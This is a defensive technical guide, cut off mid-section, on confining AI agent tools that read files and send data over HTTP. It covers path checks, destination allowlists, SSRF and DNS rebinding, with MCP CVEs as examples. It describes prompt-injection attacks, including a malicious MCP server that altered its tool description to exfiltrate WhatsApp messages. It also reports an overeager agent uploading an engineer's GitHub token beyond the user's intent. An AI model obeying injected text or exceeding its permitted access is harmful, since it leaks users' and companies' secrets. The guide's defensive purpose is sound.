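# Controls for agent tools that read files and send data over HTTP

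## What is a tool that reads files and sends data, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. Some of these tools read files, others send data over HTTP (the protocol used by browsers and web services), and a few do both in one step. These tools have ordinary uses. A support assistant uploads application logs so a software vendor can find a fault, an office assistant attaches a contract to a message, and a coding agent publishes a finished build to a download server. But unless it is further restricted, a tool that can upload a log can also upload a password file. Security engineers use the term "exfiltration" for the transfer of data to a party not entitled to it.

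For example, a support assistant might have a tool, `send_file(path, url)`, meant to upload application logs from `/srv/app/logs` to a vendor's support service.

### Following one call

A language model only produces output, usually text. It opens no files and makes no connections. The software around it, the harness, runs its tool calls and applies permissions, and the harness first has to find out which tools exist. Many harnesses do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which external tool servers offer tools to agents. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers such calls, the harness requests a list and the server returns each tool's name, a description and a schema of its arguments. For `send_file` the schema would contain two strings. A call then runs like this:

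1. The user asks the assistant to send this morning's checkout log to the vendor.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request with the name `send_file`, the path /srv/app/logs/checkout.log and the vendor's upload address.
3. The harness compares the call with its permissions. Depending on its settings, it also shows the user the arguments and waits for approval.
4. The harness passes the call to the tool server. Since July 2026, as Model Context Protocol (2026) showed on the project's blog, this can be one self-contained HTTP request.
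5. The tool's code opens the file, connects to the address and sends the file's bytes in an HTTP request of its own.
6. The vendor's server answers with an HTTP response, perhaps a status code and a case number. The harness adds this result to the model's input, and the loop goes on until the model writes its final reply.

The harness sends the tool server only a file path and an address. The tool then sends the file's contents to that address in its own request. Defenders care about this second request because it carries data out of the agent's environment (egress).

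The message format does not ensure that the file is a log, because the path of a private key is also a string and satisfies the schema. Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs and advises clients to show users the inputs before calling the server, to prevent "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Whoever builds the server or the harness still has to write those checks. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), quotes the standard's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level."

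### Two tools can do the work of one

Removing `send_file` would achieve little if the assistant kept a file reader and a general HTTP client. The model calls the reader, the harness puts the file's text into the model's input, and the model copies that text into the arguments of an HTTP request. Each tool looks harmless by itself because neither can both read a file and send it, so limits have to cover the agent's whole set of tools. That set is hard to foresee with MCP. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) objected in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the standard encourages users to mix tools from different sources.

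Unlike the pair of separate tools, `send_file` can send a file's contents without the model receiving them. With separate tools, the contents pass through the model, which can summarise, translate or re-encode them before sending. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the contents too. *Kairos* (2026), a design for enforcing security rules at the boundary of an agent's environment, treats the connection to the model provider as internal and assumes that the provider does not collude with the attacker. Anyone who lets a hosted model read private files makes a similar assumption, even if they don't state it. Whoever reviews the tool can decide which of the two designs is easier to control.

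### The intended policy and its four controls

The policy for `send_file` allows the assistant to read only log files under /srv/app/logs. It may send them only to the company's own support case at the vendor's upload address, and the user must approve each upload first. The company must be able to find out later what the assistant sent and where.

Four controls put this into practice. A directory allowlist names the directories a tool may read from, and a destination allowlist names the hosts or addresses it may send to. The tool refuses all other paths and destinations. A confirmation prompt asks the user to approve a tool call before it runs. An audit log records tool calls and policy decisions for later review.

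### Four causes of a leak

Prompt injection, the cause that gets the most attention, occurs when an agent follows text in the content it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Willison, who coined the term, explains that the user's request, a web page and an email all end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. For the support assistant, the injected text could be in a customer's ticket or in the log, because logs often record what strangers type into forms.

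Sources disagree about how far better models will solve prompt injection. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that it may never be "totally mitigated". Willison describes a more encouraging test from the summer of 2026, which the AI company Anthropic commissioned from a third party, Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent that leaves most approvals to software. That is a strong result, but the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and an attacker can choose scenarios that no tester thought of. Even 720 independent attempts without a success would be consistent with a true success rate of about 0.4 per cent. Willison wants more independent confirmation, which seems right.

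An agent can also leak data without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes a case in which an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal compute cluster. Anthropic attributes such incidents to overeager models that take initiative in ways the user did not intend. Similarly, a support assistant might add a configuration file containing a database password to a log upload because the file would be useful to the vendor.

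The tool itself can also have bugs. Its code may read or send something other than what the model legitimately requested, or it may allow a request that it should have refused. NSA describes open-source MCP agents that exposed sensitive server data because simple tools executed unsanitised parameters.

Last, the tool's author may be dishonest, or an attacker may have taken over the author's account or server. The NSA guidance describes a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server got an assistant to expose a user's WhatsApp messages, which the assistant could reach through a separate, trustworthy server. The malicious server used its own tool's description to manipulate the assistant, so this was also prompt injection. It showed a harmless description at installation and changed it after the second use. According to NSA, servers a user has already approved can often change their capabilities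 without new approval.

The controls bear on these causes very unevenly:

| Cause | Directory and destination allowlists | Confirmation prompt | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Hold whatever the model outputs | Works if the user notices the wrong file or address | Shows the call afterwards |
| Agent's mistake or overreach | Hold whatever the model outputs | Works if the user knows that the file is private | Shows the call afterwards |
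| Bug in the tool | Hold only if the check sits outside the faulty code | Shows the arguments, which may differ from what the code does | Reliable only if other software writes it |
| Dishonest or compromised author | Hold only if the check sits outside the tool | Shows the arguments, which may differ from what the code does | Reliable only if other software writes it |

Checks outside the tool include a sandbox, in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process can reach, and an egress proxy, a separate process through which all outbound traffic must pass. Review before installation matters most for bugs and dishonest authors, because in those cases the weak point is the user's trust in the tool.

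### The lethal trifecta

Willison's rule of thumb for prompt-injection risk, which many practitioners now use, is that an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The external channel can be as simple as an API call, an image that loads from a remote server, or a link that the user clicks.

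`send_file` supplies both private data and external communication, and the tickets and logs supply untrusted content, so the support assistant has the whole trifecta from the start. Willison advises removing one of the three elements. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. In a later post, one of his *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, he argues that external communication is usually the easiest element to restrict without making the agent much less useful. This assistant can't do its job without uploading files, so the practical way to apply his advice is to restrict uploads to one recipient.

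The rule covers only theft by an outsider. An agent that has private data and a way to send it can also leak that data by mistake, without any untrusted content, as happened with the token in Anthropic's incident log.

### Two older problems

Computer scientists encountered both parts of this problem decades before language models. In 1973, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. He noted that a program that computes the wrong answer leaves the customer with evidence, while one that leaks data generally leaves no sign.

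Lampson sorted the escape routes into three kinds: storage that the program can write and an outsider can read; legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service; and covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information, such as the program's effect on system load. Total isolation would close them all, but he thought it quite impractical. He instead proposed two rules. Any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. Under the second rule, which he called masking, a confined program must let its caller determine everything it puts into its legitimate and covert channels.

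The support assistant's upload is like the bill, in that it is a legitimate channel the task requires. Under full masking, the user, not the model, would choose the file and the address. Allowlists and confirmation prompts are weaker forms of masking because they let the model choose within limits that someone else has set. The rule about called programs applies directly to MCP servers, whose code the company often did not write.

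*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) applies Lampson's setting to learnt agents that can act strategically, and it keeps his advice to reduce the capacity of any covert channel that a designer cannot remove. *Kairos*, which is more practical, treats the model, its tools, its memory and the processes it starts as one unit whose outside effects must all pass through a small, fixed set of channels. Its guarantees assume that no other channels exist, but Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

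The other old problem concerns authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler there and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

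Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and could not keep them apart. `send_file` has the same problem. The tool server's account may be able to read much of the disk, while the path comes from a model whose input mixes the user's words with a stranger's. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it, so a file name alone grants no access. For the support assistant, that could mean using a handle to a log the user has picked instead of a free-form path.

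He was also sceptical about checking file names, since users had good reasons to write to other directories and every new rule broke some legitimate program. That objection is weaker here because the tool has one purpose and its files are kept in one place, which makes it a nearly ideal case for a directory allowlist.

Writers on agents use Hardy's term "confused deputy" in two senses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it strictly, for attacks in which an authenticated user lacks permission for a resource and the agent uses its own permission on the user's behalf. This covers an employee who gets the assistant to fetch payroll records the employee isn't allowed to see, but not a stranger who plants an instruction in a log file, because the stranger isn't an authenticated user. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* uses the wider sense and calls the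 language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could rebuild its compiler to keep two authorities separate, but nobody yet knows how to build a language model that dependably separates instructions from data, so the software around the model has to separate them.

### A leak as a conjunction

All of this fits into one expression. A leak needs four things at once:

S ∧ T ∧ E ∧ R

S is a secret that the tool can read, T is a trigger for sending it, E is an open path out, and R is a recipient who can collect the data. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the leak can't happen if any term is false. The expression is adapted from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), which has a fifth term for the agent's authority to act. Here T includes that authority, because an assistant that holds `send_file` is authorized to use it until a user or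 a rule refuses a call. Matsuoka's recipient is an adversary. To cover accidents, R must also include anyone who can open the data without being entitled to it, such as other users of the cluster that received the engineer's token.

The directory allowlist works on S by keeping keys and customer records out of the tool's reach, but it makes S false only if the logs themselves contain nothing secret. The confirmation prompt works on T. The model may still produce a bad call, but the call doesn't run without approval. The destination allowlist works on E, and also on R if it is precise enough to allow only the company's own support case rather than a whole host that the vendor's other customers also use. The audit log makes no term false, but it is useful because, as Lampson observed, leaks leave no sign. A company that can see what left can still cancel a stolen password before somebody uses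 it.

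## How can a tool be confined to approved directories?

The directory allowlist for `send_file` has a single entry, /srv/app/logs. Checking only that a path starts with those characters is not enough, because such a path can still lead outside the directory. The reference MCP server for file access shipped with a version of this check. The tool must resolve each path to its actual location before comparing it with the allowlist.

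### The check, step by step

Directions can mislead in two ways. Two dots in a path mean "go up one directory". A symbolic link is a small file that holds another path, and the operating system normally follows it without telling the program. The canonical path is the real location of a file, which the operating system finds by working through the dots and links. A correct check uses it like this:

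1. Take the requested path. If it is relative, join it to a fixed base directory.
2. Ask the operating system for the canonical path of the result, and for the canonical path of the allowed directory.
3. Split both into components (the names between the slashes) and compare them one by one.
4. If they match, open that same file and send the bytes from the open file.

Write the allowed directory's components as a₁ … aₘ and the file's as c₁ … cₙ. The tool may go on only if

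n > m and cᵢ = aᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

The table applies the rule to some requests. The base directory is /srv/app/logs, so m is 3 and the components are srv, app and logs.

| Requested path | Canonical path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| checkout.log | /srv/app/logs/checkout.log | Allowed |
| archive/../checkout.log | /srv/app/logs/checkout.log | Allowed |
| ../config/database.yml | /srv/app/config/database.yml | Refused: third component is "config" |
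| ../logs-private/payments.log | /srv/app/logs-private/payments.log | Refused: third component is "logs-private" |
| latest.log, a link to checkout.log | /srv/app/logs/checkout.log | Allowed |
| debug.log, a link to the database configuration | /srv/app/config/database.yml | Refused: third component is "config" |

The comparison goes by component because a plain string comparison would let through /srv/app/logs-private, which begins with the same characters as /srv/app/logs but is outside that directory.

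Step 2 needs the operating system because the text of a path isn't enough to determine which file it refers to. If archive is a symbolic link, a Unix system resolves archive/../checkout.log by following the link first and then going up from the directory it reaches, which may be nowhere near the logs. Deleting "archive/.." from the path could therefore give a different file. The tool also needs to resolve the allowed directory. If an administrator has moved the logs to a bigger disk and left a link at /srv/app/logs, a tool that resolves only the file's path would refuse every log.

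Every component that resolves a path also has to use the same base directory in step 1. If the harness resolves "checkout.log" relative to one directory and the tool server resolves it relative to another, the harness will approve one file and the tool will open a different one.

Developers can use an existing function, `safe_join`, instead of writing these checks themselves. It is in the *path_security* module of Model Context Protocol's Python library, and it takes the base directory and the requested path. It rejects absolute paths, because Python's joining operator silently discards the base when the second part is absolute. It then resolves the joined path and raises an error if the file lies outside the base. With `safe_join`, the support assistant would pass `checkout.log` instead of the full path, which is also a better interface. The same module has a simpler function that only checks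 the path's text for `..`. Its documentation recommends `safe_join` wherever the base is known, because a text check can't detect links.

Windows also complicates path checks because it ignores trailing dots and spaces in file names, reserves names such as NUL and COM1 for devices, and usually treats upper and lower case as equal. The document converter all2md therefore resolves its allowlist entries to canonical form, which also normalizes letter case.

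### Two flaws in the reference server

MCP's maintainers publish a filesystem server as a model for other developers. In March 2025 Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate reported that its directory limits could be bypassed, and Anthropic released a patch on 1 July. The two flaws he found correspond to steps 3 and 2 of the check.

CVE-2025-53110 arose from a string comparison. The server tested whether the requested path started with the text of an allowed directory, so neighbouring directories whose longer names began with the same text also passed. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists as affected all versions up to 0.6.2 and, after a change in the project's numbering, those from 2025.1.14 until the fix in 2025.7.1. The entry gives a severity of 7.3 out of 10 (high) on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Miggo's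 *CVE-2025-53110*, an analysis of the patch, the developers replaced the string test with a dedicated function that checks whether a path lies within an allowed directory.

CVE-2025-53109 concerned symbolic links and also scored 7.3. The server resolved links and raised an error when a target lay outside the allowed directories. But the code that caught this error was written to let the agent create new files. A new file has nothing to resolve, so the code checked its parent directory instead. It did the same for a forbidden link, and let the request through because the link's parent directory was allowed.

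The records differ slightly on which version fixed the link flaw. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), which copies the official vulnerability record, lists 0.6.4 or 2025.7.01, while OSV's *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), from GitHub's advisory, lists 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1. Versions 2025.7.1 and later include both fixes.

Comparing path components instead of matching string prefixes avoids the prefix flaw, and a test using a directory with a similar name can detect it. A code reviewer who understood what the check did would probably have caught it.

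 A reviewer only has to ask what the line does with a neighbouring directory.

The link flaw is subtler. The developers had anticipated links and written the right test, but their code mishandled the refusal. A refusal has to end the request, so the code that handles missing files must not catch it. `send_file` can be stricter because it only reads files. It needs no exception for files that don't exist yet, so it can refuse the request on any error while resolving the path.

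The breakdown behind both scores rates the possible harm to systems beyond the server as high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the possible harm to the server itself as high only for availability. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) also includes a note from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which knew of no exploitation when the record appeared on 2 July 2025. When Beber later asked Claude to reflect, it remarked that it had read outside its permitted directories.

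Other developers have since made similar mistakes. NVD's *CVE-2025-67366* describes a different filesystem server that checked the path before resolving the links. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7400* (2026) records a path traversal flaw in another server's allowlist function, and the developer fixed the flaw in version 1.1.0. In September 2026, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-86439* (2026) reported that the MCP tool knowns did not validate its path arguments before version 0.30.0. A product page that says "supports allowed directories" is therefore weak evidence that the tool is confined to them until somebody has tested it with the cases in the table.

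### The gap between checking and opening

Even a perfect comparison reflects the disk only at the moment of the check. If the tool checks a path and then opens it by name, another process can replace part of the path with a symbolic link between the two steps. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. According to its documentation, `safe_join` is open to this race because it checks links at a single point in time and does not detect a later swap.

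Whether validating the path is enough depends on who can write to the disk. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, a post on the Go programming language's blog, accepts that it can be enough when attackers have no access to the local file system. A support assistant that only reads logs may come close to meeting that condition. But many agents also have a tool that writes files or runs commands, and Neil points out that unpacking an archive can plant a symbolic link. An assistant that unpacks customers' attachments could therefore give an attacker a way to plant one.

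If the harness checks the path and then waits for the user's approval, several minutes may pass before the tool opens the file. The harness's check is still useful for showing the user the file's real location, but the tool has to enforce the directory limit when it opens the file.

The remedy is to check and open the path in a single operation. This relies on file descriptors, which are an operating system's references to open files and directories. A descriptor keeps referring to the same file or directory even if someone renames it or puts something else at its path.

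On Linux, a tool can confine file access to an approved directory by opening files with `openat2`. The tool opens the directory, such as `/srv/app/logs`, once and keeps the descriptor. For each request, it passes `openat2` the descriptor, the requested path and the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. The kernel resolves the path, and the call fails if any step leaves the directory. According to the manual page *openat2(2)*, the call also returns an error when the kernel can't confirm that a `..` component stayed inside, for instance because another process was moving directories at the time. The tool can then retry the call.

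There are some practical catches:

- RESOLVE_BENEATH rejects absolute symbolic links, even one that leads back into the log directory. A log rotation script that maintains latest.log has to create a relative link.
- The flag currently also blocks "magic links", special links in Linux's process directory that can lead out of a container. The manual warns that this may change and advises setting RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS explicitly.
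- The call has existed since Linux 5.6, but the standard C library has no wrapper for it, so programmers have to invoke it by hand or through another library.

Operating-system developers have got this wrong too. FreeBSD's earlier flag for the same purpose had a bug that made it effectively insecure, and FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one modelled on Linux's.

Go offers the same protection in a more convenient form. Since version 1.24 a program can open a directory as an `os.Root`, and every file it opens through that object has to lie inside. For a single file there is a shortcut, and the core of `send_file` would be one line:

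`f, err := os.OpenInRoot("/srv/app/logs", name)`

The tool then sends what it reads from `f` and never uses the file's name again. If it closes the file and hands the path to an upload library, the library will open the path a second time, and by then the path may lead to a file outside the approved directories.

Support varies among other languages. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling*, a comparison by a security company, recommends the cap-std library for Rust and finds that Python has the necessary parts but leaves programmers to combine them. Neil notes that the Node.js file API lacks the calls that open a file relative to a directory descriptor. This matters because the reference MCP filesystem server runs on Node.js. Miggo found that the 2025 patch also dealt with a link race, but if Snyk is right about Node.js, path-based code can shorten the time between checking a path and opening the file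 but can't eliminate it. A team that can choose the language for a new `send_file` has a good reason to pick one with better support.

### Where users set the directories

Docker's *Filesystem Tool* documentation describes one of the more careful designs, used in a tool that Docker supplies to agents. The user sets an `allow_list` and a `deny_list` in the agent's configuration. The tool resolves symbolic links before the check and then opens files through Go's `os.Root`, so a link has to get past both. It also rejects links whose target doesn't exist instead of treating them as new files, which rules out the kind of confusion behind CVE-2025-53109.

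These restrictions are off by default. With an empty `allow_list`, the tool can reach anything the agent's process can reach. An entry of "." allows the directory where the user started the agent, which is sensible in a project folder but much less so in a home directory.

The reference MCP server has the opposite default and must be given a list of allowed directories. According to crypto-deploy's copy of its manual, *Filesystem MCP Server*, users name these directories on the command line when they start the server, which reports an error if neither they nor the client provide any. However, a client can also send its own list, known as roots, which completely replaces the command-line list, according to the same manual. Starting the server with /srv/app/logs therefore doesn't fix the limit, because the client's settings can widen it.

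Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), in the July 2026 version of the specification, calls roots "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism" and adds that the protocol does not enforce them. Servers "should" respect roots, which in standards language is a recommendation, not a requirement, so a dishonest or careless server can ignore them. Roots have caused a good deal of confusion. In the November 2025 version, Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025) stated that they "define the boundaries of where servers can operate", which a reader could easily take for a security control.

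The same version deprecates roots. They stay in the specification for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt them. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, the proposal behind the change, cites low adoption, vague meaning, and the availability of more explicit alternatives. It also cites a small security benefit from removing roots, since they expose the layout of the user's disk to servers.

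Developers who relied on roots as a boundary need to choose a replacement carefully. The specification suggests passing directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration, and the *Deprecated features* page for the Model Context Protocol's Python library also recommends ordinary tool arguments. A tool argument can tell a server which project the user has open, but it can't limit access, because the model fills it in and a model that follows injected text can fill in any directory. For `send_file`, the allowed directory belongs in the server's configuration, where neither the model nor the client can change it.

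### What a correct check lets through

A tool can do all of this properly and still send something it shouldn't, because a path check doesn't examine a file's contents. The most common cause is probably secrets in logs. Applications log session tokens, email addresses and sometimes whole requests, especially when a developer has turned on detailed logging to investigate a fault, which is also when somebody is likely to send the logs to a vendor. The best fix is for the application to leave secrets out when it writes the log.

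A hard link, which is rarer, is a second name for the same file on disk. It has no target to resolve, so if someone gives a private file a second name inside /srv/app/logs, that path passes the directory check. After opening a file, a tool can get the number of names from the operating system and refuse the file if it has more than one. This blocks few legitimate log files, although some backup and rotation schemes use hard links.

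Similarly, an administrator can use a bind mount to make another directory appear inside the log directory, so the path really does run through the log directory. `os.Root` doesn't stop this. Neil explains that it defends against things ordinary users can create, such as symbolic links, and that creating a bind mount takes administrator rights. That seems a reasonable limit for defending against attackers, but administrators also make mistakes, particularly with containers, where bind mounts are routine. On Linux, the flag RESOLVE_NO_XDEV makes `openat2` refuse any path that crosses into another mount. The flag still works if /srv/app/logs is itself a mount, since the kernel compares the file's mount with that of the starting directory.

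Ordinary file permissions help when a private file can be reached through an extra name or a mount. If `send_file` runs under an account that can read the logs and little else, neither route gives it new rights to the file. Kernel-enforced limits, such as Landlock on Linux, can restrict the tool's access further.

An allowlist that is too broad can expose sensitive files without any trick to bypass the check. If a user's home directory is on the list, the check will correctly approve access to the SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser profiles and shell histories inside it.

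### Allowlists and deny rules

When an approved directory is broad, the usual approach is to deny access to the sensitive parts of it. Docker's example allows the working directory and the whole home directory, but denies `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. Deny entries take precedence, so the tool refuses access to SSH keys in `~/.ssh` even though the home directory is on the allowlist.

This is better than nothing, but it is a poor example to copy. Those two directories hold SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials. Other parts of the home directory commonly hold credentials for other cloud providers, Kubernetes clusters and package registries, as well as exported passwords in a downloads folder. Whoever writes the deny list has to think of all of these, and check for new ones whenever the user installs a program. A forgotten entry in a deny list leaves a secret available without anyone noticing, whereas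 a forgotten entry in an allowlist only stops the assistant from sending a harmless file, and somebody complains.

Deny rules are appropriate inside a directory that the tool needs as a whole. The standard example is a coding agent, which has to read a project's source code. Many projects keep passwords and API keys in a file called .env alongside that code, so limiting the agent to certain directories can't separate the two. yoker, a small open-source agent project, combines the approaches. Its path check requires a file to be within the permitted directories, then blocks sensitive name patterns, limits file size and filters by extension.

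Rules that block files by name must check the canonical path, which is the file's actual location after any links are resolved. Otherwise, an agent could read .env through a link called notes.txt. These rules also miss copies under other names, such as a backup left by an editor or a colleague. Users should check that a rule blocks reading. By default, Docker's tool leaves out files that match a project's .gitignore, which lists files for the version control system Git to skip and often includes .env. But this setting applies only to listings and searches, so an agent that knows or guesses a file's name can still ask for it.

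For `send_file`, an allowlist is more reliable than a blocklist. The tool can accept only regular files whose names end in .log or .log.gz, up to a fixed size. It then rejects a stray .env file in the log directory even if nobody thought to block it.

### How narrow can the directory be?

/srv/app would be too broad for the support assistant because it contains the configuration with the database password. /srv/app/logs is much better, but it may hold logs that the vendor should not see, such as records of payments or staff logins. The company could instead create /srv/app/logs/vendor and have a script copy only the logs of the vendor's component there, with customer data removed.

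A useful test is to imagine the assistant sending every file in the directory to the vendor. The directory is narrow enough if this wouldn't concern the company, but too broad if the company would have to notify its customers, however good the path check is. The answer depends on the recipient as well as the files, so some systems use labels that tie a directory to a destination.

Confining a tool to approved directories can block legitimate work. To diagnose a fault, the vendor may ask for files stored elsewhere, such as the web server's log in /var/log or a crash dump. The export script may also have removed the line that explains the fault. Hardy's complaint that every file-name rule breaks some legitimate use applies here, and it applies more strongly to a coding agent than to a log uploader, because a coding agent confined to one source folder can't run tests that depend on a shared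 library in a neighboring folder.

When the approved directory doesn't contain a file people need, they tend to widen access in a hurry. For example, someone who needs one file from /var/log might approve all of /var/log and never remove it. It's safer to approve only the subdirectory that holds the file, or to have a person copy the file into the export directory. Copying takes a minute, and it means a person has looked at the file's name and decided that the vendor should have it.

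When Docker's tool refuses a request, it returns a structured error so that the model can detect the restriction and adjust its plan. Ideally, the assistant then tells the user which file it couldn't read and why. But a model may instead try to read the file with another tool, so every tool that can read files, including a command line, needs the same list of approved directories.

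## How can a tool check where it is sending data?

The simplest way to control where `send_file` sends data is to stop the model from writing the address. The support assistant uploads to only one vendor, so the tool could accept a case number instead of a URL and build the address from a host name in its own configuration. Where possible, this is better for the same reason that passing `checkout.log` is better than passing a full path.

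Other tools can't be limited to a fixed address. Some vendors issue a new upload address for each case, and an agent that reads web pages has to visit whichever sites are relevant to the user's question. Even with a fixed address, other people's computers affect where the data goes. The domain name system (DNS) translates the host name into a numeric address, and the server at that address can redirect the request elsewhere. A tool therefore has to check the destination at several points before it sends the file.

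### From the URL to the connection

Suppose the destination allowlist has one entry, uploads.vendor.example. The tool should handle each request in this order:

1. Parse the URL once into its scheme, host, port, path and query, and build the request from those same parts.
2. Refuse any scheme except HTTPS and any port except 443, the standard one for HTTPS.
3. Compare the whole host name with the allowlist.
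4. Look up the host's numeric (IP) address.
5. Refuse private and other internal addresses. Connect to the address that passed, without a second lookup.
6. If the server answers with a redirect, refuse it or start again at step 1 with the new URL.
7. If a permitted redirect leads to a different host, leave out any credentials meant for the first one.

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| https://uploads.vendor.example/cases/4711 | Allowed |
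| http://uploads.vendor.example/cases/4711 | Refused at step 2: not HTTPS |
| https://uploads.vendor.example.net/cases/4711 | Refused at step 3: a different host |
| https://www.vendor.example/cases/4711 | Refused at step 3: the vendor's website, but not on the list |
| The allowed URL, when DNS answers 10.0.0.8 | Refused at step 5: a private address |
| The allowed URL, when the server redirects to an unlisted host | Refused at step 6 |

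Parsing the URL once ensures that the check and the HTTP library use the same host. A URL can contain a user name before the host, so a check that searches the text for the vendor's name may find it in the user name while the library connects to a different host. `send_file` can refuse URLs with a user name, since no upload needs one.

HTTPS encrypts the log in transit and requires the server to prove, with a certificate, that it controls the host name. The certificate also helps protect against false DNS answers, because a machine that receives the vendor's traffic by mistake won't normally have the vendor's certificate.

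Host checks can have the same prefix error as the reference filesystem server. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* describes it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose web-fetching tool recognised trusted documentation sites by the start of the address. Anyone can register a longer domain that begins with a trusted name. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), before version 1.0.111 fixed the check, the error could have led the agent to contact an attacker's server without the user's consent.

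Matching the end of the name is closer to right, because host names put their most significant part last, but it also needs care. Docker's *Fetch Tool*, the manual for a tool that lets agents read web pages, explains that an entry for example.com matches docs.example.com but not badexample.com. The tool also ignores case and strips a trailing dot. However, none of its patterns can match a host name without also matching its subdomains. That is convenient for reading documentation, but for uploads the company should know exactly which host receives the file, because old, unmaintained subdomains are a common target for attackers to take over.

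A tool has to check the host before looking it up because the lookup itself sends data. To resolve a name, a DNS resolver usually has to send it to the domain's own name server. If the model can choose the name freely, it can put private data in it, and refusing the connection after the lookup is too late to stop the leak.

### Server-side request forgery

Step 5 is meant to prevent server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to make network requests to places the attacker can't reach. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* gives the example of a web application that fetches an image from any URL a visitor supplies. The application can access the company's intranet but the visitor can't, so the visitor supplies an intranet address and the application returns the response.

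An agent with a web tool is in the same position as that application, and injected text can take the place of the visitor. In June 2026, an individual author submitted a draft to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, that lists three kinds of target: internal network services, services that accept connections only from their own machine, and cloud providers' metadata services. A metadata service, often at the address 169.254.169.254, can give a cloud machine its access credentials. The draft is only a proposal, but its central rule, that an MCP server must treat every tool-call parameter as untrusted, is sound.

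A forged request made through `send_file` might change something in an internal service that was never meant to receive the upload. The service's response would also enter the model's input, and a later call could send that response outside the company.

OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), from a foundation that publishes widely used guidance on web security, recommends an allowlist for scheme, port and destination, with redirects disabled. It advises against using a deny list, which blocks specific addresses. Deny lists fail partly because the same IP address can be written in many ways. Docker says its `blocked_domains` setting compares text and doesn't recognise an address in decimal, hexadecimal or octal form. Checking the address when the software connects avoids this problem, because by then the software has converted every form to the same number.

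### DNS rebinding

A domain's owner controls which addresses DNS returns for it and can change them from one second to the next. In DNS rebinding, the owner returns a public address when the tool checks the name and an internal one when the tool connects. This is the same kind of race as when an attacker changes a symbolic link after a tool checks a file path but before it opens the file.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-26013* (2026), a February advisory, describes a flaw in LangChain, a framework for building agents. A function that counted the tokens in a message fetched any image address the message contained without validating it. By April the code validated the address, but it then fetched the image in a separate operation with its own DNS lookup, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026). The impact was small because the code passed the response straight to an image library. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-76*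 (2026) rates this second flaw 3.1 out of 10 and lists versions before 1.1.14 as affected. The same flaw would be more serious in an upload tool, which would already have sent the file by the time it received a response.

The fix is to apply the address rule to the numeric address just before the tool connects to it. Many network libraries support this. Go's dialer, for example, can run a function after it looks up the hostname and before it connects.

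Docker's fetch tool works this way. By default it refuses loopback addresses (the machine itself), the three private IPv4 ranges, link-local addresses (which include the metadata service), multicast addresses and the unspecified address. Before checking, it converts IPv4 addresses written in IPv6 notation to their ordinary form. It refuses even an allowlisted name if that name resolves to a private address, unless the operator has set `allow_private_ips`. The documented list doesn't mention fc00::/7, the IPv6 counterpart of the private IPv4 ranges, so a company that uses those addresses internally should test whether the tool blocks them.

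Docker also documents an exception for its own domains. When Docker Desktop is running, requests to those domains can go through Desktop's proxy, which applies its own policy. A tool can check the final address only for connections it makes itself, so a company that routes its traffic through a proxy has to apply the address rule at the proxy.

These checks protect the company's network from the agent, but they don't stop it from sending data to an attacker's server, which has an ordinary public address. By default, Docker's tool blocks requests to the metadata service but allows requests to any public host, except sites whose crawler rules disallow it. "SSRF protection" on a product page therefore doesn't mean that data can't leave. To restrict where the tool can send data, the operator has to set `allowed_domains`.

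### Redirects and credentials

A redirect is a response that gives the client a new URL. Most HTTP libraries follow it without notifying the program that made the request. If the redirect's status code is 307 or 308, the client repeats the request with the same body. A tool that checks only the URL in the tool call could therefore approve one recipient and then send the complete file to another.

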